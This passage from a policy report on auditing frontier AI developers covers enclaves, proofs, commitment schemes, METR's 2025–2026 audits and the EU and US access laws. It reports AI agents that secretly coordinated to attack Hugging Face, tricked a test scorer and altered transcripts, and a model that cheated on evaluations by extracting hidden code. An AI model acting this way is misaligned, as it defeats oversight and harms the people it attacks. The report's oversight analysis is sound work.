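A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer with hardware-encrypted memory, so even the computer's operator can't read or change what runs inside. The hardware also signs a record of the enclave's software, using a key that the operator can't extract. Outsiders can check the signature on this record, which is called an attestation.

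Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine enclaves with commitments in three steps:

1. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a new enclave. The developer sends in its weights and the auditor sends in its test code and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
2. The enclave hashes the weights, code and questions and runs the tests. It publishes the result in a public log, with the hashes and an attestation.
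3. When a customer sends a question, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the audited one. The customer gets an answer with an attestation that links it to the audit result.

An enclave can also compress the model and attest that the smaller version came from the original, which solves the problem of routine changes.

This procedure proves that a particular set of weights produced both the test result and the answer a particular customer received, without revealing the weights to the auditor. The developer never sees the auditor's questions, which also gives the auditor the private knowledge that Godinot's theorem requires.

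Everyone still has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different manufacturers. That would make the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights. Customers whose requests go to ordinary servers get no attestation, and so no assurance. An attestation also shows only which model ran, so an attested model may still misbehave on questions nobody tested.

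The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors, because its enclaves could not include the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for a GPU without an enclave. Most of that 48-fold increase came from the lack of a GPU, since similar processors without an enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times as much as the GPU.

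Newer Nvidia GPUs support enclaves directly, and several teams have measured how much this slows a model down. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one H100 chip. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla, did the same in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026), of Confidential.ai, a company in this field, used up to eight of the newer B200 chips in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

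| Study | Model | Chips | Output lost to the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 3% with many users, 15% with one |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 B200 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report larger gaps than the table does, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower speed and the table divides by the normal speed. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on H100 chips. Software settings may explain part of the spread, since Asad and Grunseid lost 30% to 40% with poorly configured software. The attestation itself seems to add almost no slowdown, since *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation system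 had no effect on the speed of a model already running in an enclave.

The largest model Asad and Grunseid tested was Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters and ran on a single server with eight chips. They didn't test models spread over several servers, where enclaves are harder to use, and some leading closed models may need more than one server. They also measured only speed and assumed the enclave was secure. On this evidence, the slowdown from using an enclave is no longer a strong reason for a developer to refuse attestation, at least for models that fit on one server.

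### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that the weights with a given hash produce a given answer to a given question. The developer computes a proof along with the answer. The auditor checks the proof against the hash, the question and the answer, and learns nothing else about the weights. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer.

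Like an attestation, a proof covers only the answer it accompanies and doesn't show that the model is safe. The main obstacle is the computation that proofs require. Cai and colleagues call the overhead for large language models substantial, and Schnabl and colleagues say proof systems are orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Neither paper measures the overhead or names the largest model for which anyone has produced a proof, so the case for zero-knowledge proofs is harder to assess than the case for enclaves. Godinot adds that cryptographic audits are very intrusive for the company and have not yet been adopted.

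Slow proofs could still be useful for spot checks. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as the answer, proving a ten-second answer would take almost three hours, which rules out proving every answer. But the auditor could save answers it received as a customer and demand proofs for 30 of them. If a tenth of all answers came from a different model, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those. The 30 proofs would take about three and a half days on one machine. The developer would have to record the random choices behind each answer, but it could not change the answers, because the auditor would already have them.

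### A commitment filed before the draw

Suppose the developer in the running example has two models. Model A has the hidden violation, which gives the developer $100 million to gain and $1 billion to lose, while model B complies and brings no extra gain. The auditor follows the plan announced earlier and runs deep audits on a random 13% of releases.

1. On 1 March, the developer files the hashes of the release's weights, standing instructions and filters in a public log.
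2. On 15 March, the auditor draws the releases it will examine.
3. If the draw selects this release, the developer loads the model into an audit enclave. The hashes must match those of 1 March.
4. For as long as the release is on sale, every answer to a customer carries an attestation with the same hashes. The auditor checks some of these as an anonymous customer.

The order of the first two steps matters, and so does the fourth step.

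| Arrangement | Developer's best way to profit from A | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Run A, and show B if selected | +$100 million |
| Hashes filed before the draw, answers not attested | File B and run A | +$100 million |
| Hashes filed after the draw, answers attested | Run B if selected, and A otherwise | +$87 million |
| Hashes filed before the draw, answers attested | File A and run A | −$4 million |

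In the last arrangement, showing B to the auditor would produce a hash mismatch, so the developer faces the full 80% chance of detection whenever it is selected in the draw. Complying is then the better choice, with a payoff of zero. Nuclear operators who file declarations before a random visit are in the same position.

The developer could also file B and use A for only some requests. If it used A for a tenth of them, it might gain $10 million. A single anonymous check would have a 10% chance of receiving an answer without a valid attestation, so the developer's expected loss would be $100 million. One missing attestation could be an innocent fault, so the auditor should check repeatedly before accusing the developer. With 50 checks, the chance of receiving at least one answer from A is 99.5%.

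These figures assume that the developer loses as much from a hash mismatch, or from refusing to load the model, as from a proven violation. The scheme also depends on outsiders receiving the model's answers, so it can't cover a model that runs only inside the company. If the developer doesn't file a hash for that model, auditors would need records of what the company's chips were running to learn that the model exists.

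## What auditors were allowed to see in 2025 and 2026

When a model runs only inside the company that built it, outsiders can't test it themselves and depend on what the company shows them. In 2025 and 2026, several developers invited evaluators to examine such models and records of their behavior. The published results are best read as case reports. They describe what the auditors saw and found, but they can't be used to calculate the probability that an audit detects a problem, because nobody knows what the auditors missed. The sample is also skewed, because the developers took part by choice and a single nonprofit, METR, carried out most of the best-documented audits.

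### Testing the model, then asking the company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For a month from 16 February, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it notes in the report.

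According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which agents pursue their own goals, such as getting more computing power. David Rein, a tester placed inside Anthropic, found weaknesses in its permissions and monitoring, but also found that the models were too bad at some of the necessary steps to do serious damage yet. Testing the models alone would have shown their limits but not these weaknesses, because the permissions and monitoring are part of the company's own systems.

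METR had narrower access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought, all through the API. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this access is close to AL1, the lowest level.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

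| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but because the test had failed, it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

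METR's assessments of two Anthropic models show a similar shift toward relying on the developer's information. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported its view that progress was roughly on trend. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, its main evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had API access for ten business days, half the EU Code's minimum for most evaluations, and used it to run a few tests of its own.

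As models become too capable for the available tests, auditors depend more on what developers tell them. An honest developer's figures may well be better evidence than a rushed test, but if the developer is dishonest, its figures are little use unless the auditor can check them against internal records. A short test before release doesn't allow that check.

OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved. METR found the disclosure reassuring, because a company that notices and reports obvious misconduct would probably notice worse. But if later models misbehave less, they may have improved or they may have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the company's systems.

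### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provides the best account of what auditors' access involves. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

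OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in a proposal METR had already published for inquiries of this kind. The agreement omitted three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

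The agreement also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The investigators therefore studied the agents' conduct in depth but hardly examined the company's. That scope was reasonable for learning about AI behaviour, but it gave even skilled investigators little chance of catching the company concealing something. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the dates covered by the inquiry excluded both.

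The investigators' access improved during the inquiry. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. For that visit and the next, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators noted gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, it would have covered less than a quarter of them.

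An auditor who receives records from the company under investigation needs a way to check that they are complete. METR could compare the transcripts with a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If missing agents had written even 3% of the messages, a sample of 100 would very probably have included at least one of theirs.

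OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check could not rule out a deliberate omission from both. It would still make such an omission harder, because the company would have to alter two large sets of records consistently. Auditors could use the same random tracing to check a developer's list of models against its computing records. The agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts, a weakness unrelated to OpenAI's choices.

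The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

There was too much material for any human team to read. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had been only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.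 About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but it couldn't rule that out.

The auditor was in an awkward position because it relied on a model that belonged to the company under investigation and had been involved in the incident. A rival's model would avoid this conflict, but OpenAI would have good reason not to send its transcripts to a rival. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's premises might be a workable compromise, though that model would be somewhat less capable. At a minimum, a second model could repeat a sample of the analysis.

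METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how to trick the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test in which many of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. It could mark where it had removed something, in wording that both sides accepted. It also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI.

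METR says in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. It writes that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been different.

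### Eleven weeks of records at Anthropic

METR's next large investigation, from 12 August to 29 October, examined Anthropic's own claims about whether AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 working weeks in total, compared with at most 18 working days on site at OpenAI.

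METR's evidence came almost entirely from what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews, of which METR held about 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

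METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's benchmark-based estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

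Outsiders can check little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses in the opening statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks in AI research. METR reported finding no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, so readers have to take one of its most worrying conclusions largely on trust. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

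The most useful finding for audit design concerned a risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

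A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic itself gave METR the document that showed the difference, so it would be unfair to call this proven concealment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Still, someone with only the public report would not have known how close the company thought it was to a factor of 2. No test of a model would have exposed the gap, which METR found by reading both versions. The public learned of it in November, about three months after the original report.

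### What the developers removed

Developers' power to change or block a report varied considerably between audits, as did how they used it. Sato, writing for METR about its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, said METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

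Anthropic had an even broader right over a review of another part of its August risk report. It could veto publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes, mostly in wording.

| Audit | What METR worked from | What the developer could do | What METR reported afterwards |
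|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | API, raw reasoning, questionnaire | Approve the text, and block conclusions based on non-public information | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face inquiry | About 1,300 transcripts, message board, nine researchers | Redact non-public information | Raw quotations cut to 30; some figures and background on the main model removed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Company data, one interview, ten business days of API access | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
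| August risk report, misalignment section | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto publication, and redact any part | No redactions |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of internal data, about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. It had only a right to redact what a later team wrote, yet it removed a great deal. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had read one internal report, whereas the later team had seen data on how Anthropic trains its models. Auditors with deeper access learn more that a company wants to protect, and an audit with no redactions may have been shallow, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

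An auditor who sees both the full and the redacted text can at least judge whether the redactions matter. Anthropic allowed this in 2025, when it shared both versions of a draft for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) examined each of the five redactions in a later Anthropic report. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted the intellectual property label in general, but found that one of the four passages contained only commercially sensitive information. It would also have preferred the safety label to mention operational security. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what else it had received for that earlier review, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

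This kind of check requires few resources and makes it riskier for a developer to use secrecy as a pretext. It stops short of managed access because METR can tell the public that a passage matters but can't make the company supply a substitute.

Developers may withhold evidence about the pace of research because it could help competitors move faster. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post that Brinsa quotes, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for faster progress would add to the danger. This is a good argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to a public body that keeps it secret.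 Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report, Cotra (2026) disagrees with the developers and argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, for three reasons. Competing companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. By this standard, the Hugging Face report came fairly close, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. The Anthropic assessment, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short.

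Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is the right word for much of this work. Developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too general for anyone to verify or disprove. The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was an exception because it was specific enough to check. Vague claims are a problem for science and also for deterrence, since penalizing a developer for breaking a commitment requires the commitment to be precise enough for others to tell whether it was broken.

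When a review finds fault, a company may change its claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. One assessed the original text and the other took account of revisions METR expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. Similarly, OpenAI supplied more transcripts after the investigators complained of gaps. These are encouraging signs that private criticism can work, but both companies had chosen to invite their critics, and neither case involved a finding that would have stopped a profitable release.

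### Evaluators inside the company

Each of these audits began with a negotiation over what the auditors would see. Embedding evaluators is meant to give them standing access, so that some of those negotiations are no longer needed. In October Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR, shortly after signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Anthropic aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

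EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the team's access is close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff and that the company cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. As described, these terms are clearly better than those Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

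OpenAI took a more limited approach in November, with scoped agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce develops tools for examining AI systems. Using several groups brings in different skills and makes the company's relationship with any one of them matter less. The weakness is that a developer can tell from the agreed scope what an evaluator won't examine.

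In the running example, suppose an agreement covers half of the places where a violation could be. If the evaluator draws that half at random after the developer has committed itself, the deep audit's detection probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and auditors have to cover 25% of releases instead of 12.5%. If the developer knows the half in advance, it can put the violation in the other half, where the detection probability is zero however often audits take place. A scoped agreement would be much stronger if it reserved part of the evaluators' time for questions they choose themselves, without notice.

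Standing access makes that kind of surprise easier. An embedded evaluator can look at a model during training, which Apollo considers essential, and can follow up an odd remark or an unexplained gap in a log without asking for a new agreement. Standing access also solves part of the timing problem, because a developer can't schedule a week-long violation around an evaluator who is always there. But six people can't watch everything a large developer does, so they would still need to inspect a random sample of systems and records. And if staff can decline individual requests, as they could during the acceleration assessment, an embedded team may see little more than a visiting one.

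Neither approach clearly satisfies the AI Evaluator Forum, which asked in an open letter for full editorial control and openness about access. METR has been unusually open about its access, but it has not had full editorial control, because the developer's right to redact non-public information covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Agreements could narrow this gap by letting the developer remove a secret but not the conclusion drawn from it, and by sending disputed passages to someone neither side controls.

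### Dependence on the next invitation

Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it avoids the financial pressure that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. But relying on developers for access can create similar pressure, because an evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill also loses the information it needs to do its work.

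Suppose an evaluator values its future access to a developer at W, and publishing a damaging finding raises the chance of losing that access by p. Publishing then reduces the expected value of the evaluator's future access by p × W. If p is 20%, the evaluator will hold back any finding whose publication it values at less than a fifth of all its future access. An evaluator can value access for reasons other than money or self-interest. METR's stated concern was that companies might stop inviting anyone to investigate serious incidents, which would be a loss to the public. Evaluators who care more about preventing the next disaster may value access more, so choosing conscientious people doesn't remove the pressure to withhold findings.

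Such restraint weakens deterrence as redaction does, because a developer that is caught loses less if the report is softer. A developer could also encourage the restraint with little effort, by granting generous access while reminding evaluators that the access is voluntary.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic grants and can withdraw. As evidence that METR isn't independent, Gyges quotes its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

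Gyges's September essay made a fair but limited criticism of METR's independence, and METR's record since then is better than the essay suggests. In November, shortly before Anthropic planned to go public, METR contradicted the company's public account of its own research speed and disclosed that the company had removed most of the best evidence. An evaluator that cared only about pleasing its host would be unlikely to have done that. A finding that could halt a release or lead to a large fine would be a harder test, but no published case has involved one.

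The objection about authority is more serious, because more staff and stricter rules on friendships would not answer it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Embedded evaluators therefore still depend on the developer's consent. An evaluator could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on the length of its access and on public notice if the developer ends it early, although notice would not restore the access.

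Employees can tell an auditor about records the company left out, which makes them especially valuable for detecting concealment, but they may risk their jobs by doing so. OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, and the dismissals are in dispute. Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping staff from sharing trade secrets without permission. But whatever happened in this case, other employees may conclude that speaking to an evaluator could get them fired, and they may tell auditors less as a result.

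Embedding agreements could address this by stating which staff may speak to the evaluators, on what subjects, and whether a manager may be present or learn what they said. The evaluators are bound to keep the company's secrets, so a private conversation with them exposes much less than a leak to the press. A rule protecting these conversations would raise the probability of detection without giving outsiders access to any more files.

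## Laws and pledges on access, and the penalties behind them

Every audit in the previous section took place because a developer agreed to it. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Union has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The other American rules are voluntary or only require developers to publish documents and report incidents.

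None of the texts in this table provides for random or unannounced audits.

| Text | Who can demand access | How deep it goes | How often | Maximum cost of refusal or deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to everything an employee can reach, including weights | No set frequency | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
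| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Nobody; signatories bring in outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access | For each model with systemic risk, with exceptions | No penalty of its own |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | An auditor the developer has hired | "Materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Documents and reports from the developer | No audits | $1 million per violation of its other duties |
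| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Documents and reports from the developer | No audits | $1 million, then $3 million, for its other duties |
| US executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | Nobody; developers may let the government test | Not public | For up to a month before a release | Nothing |
| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Nobody; developers hire an auditor | Undefined | No set frequency | Nothing beyond reputation |

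### What the EU can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission three powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate the model, and order the provider to fix a problem. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating steps. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but not these powers or the fines.

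The amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps catch concealment, because a violation may be in a chatbot's filters or standing instructions rather than in the underlying model.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's documents were not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. Investigating systemic risks doesn't seem to require any suspicion of the provider, so the office could probably announce a plan to evaluate a random share of the riskiest models, as Maschler's theory recommends, though it isn't required to.

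The office could not arrive unannounced, because a request for access has to state its purpose, its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. The law sets no minimum notice, so the deadline could be short. Even a day would give the provider time to restore a safety filter, though probably not to rewrite months of records convincingly. The office could also test a public model as an ordinary customer, without making a request.

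Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the servers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, depending on the aim of the evaluation. It can also ask for every level of access that employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. As written, it allows access at least as deep as AL3, the highest level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

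The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work. Under Godinot's theorem, an auditor must know something the developer doesn't, and questions that aren't logged can stay private and be reused in a later audit. The provider would still know which connection the evaluators were using and could give them a substitute model, so the evaluators would need the identity checks described earlier.

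Arms control treaties let the inspected party cover its secrets. The EU instead relies mainly on the inspectors' duty of confidentiality, and the outside experts it appoints must follow security protocols.

Finding those experts may be difficult. The Commission must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but most organisations with experience of testing leading models gained it by working with the developers. The Commission would exclude many of the best evaluators if it applied the rule strictly, but applying it leniently would admit people who hope developers will invite them to test again. Providers can object to an expert they consider biased or unqualified.

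The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties on general-purpose models. This is consistent with the theory, under which the penalty for refusing should be about as large as the penalty for being caught. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. The same maximum applies to incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. If misleading information leads the Commission to close a case, the Commission can reopen it.

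Fines take time because the provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and it can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. That threat may matter more than a fine to a developer that wants to release quickly.

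Providers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Providers conduct that search themselves, so they could abuse the second exception. Breaking the code carries no separate fine, but the duties in the Act still apply, and the Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

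### State laws in the United States

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only one of the three state laws on frontier models that requires an outside audit. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed the act on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

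These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the auditor checks whether they comply. The framework must include models that the company uses internally, so the audit can cover systems that customers never see, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But each developer writes its own framework, and a vague one is easier to comply with.

The auditor must receive all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" plainly covers documents, but it is less clear whether an auditor could insist on running tests on the model. A developer resisting such tests would probably argue that the auditor has no right to run them.

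The Illinois Act avoids some of the mistakes in Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the Act has serious weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no second team is required to recheck the work. The penalties apply to developers, so a careless auditor risks little under this law except its reputation.

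The yearly cycle is also predictable, so a developer could end a violation before the auditors arrive. The Act requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years after that. It doesn't require them to keep old model versions or activity logs, which would do more to expose a violation that had already ended.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain each type of redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The Act doesn't clearly entitle them to a fuller version, though it exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. Illinois could therefore have to decide whether to seek a penalty while knowing less about the audit than the auditor's junior staff.

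The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. The penalty applies to failing to have the audit done, ignoring the framework, and making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. Refusing an audit and lying about risk therefore cost about the same, as in the EU, but $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered.

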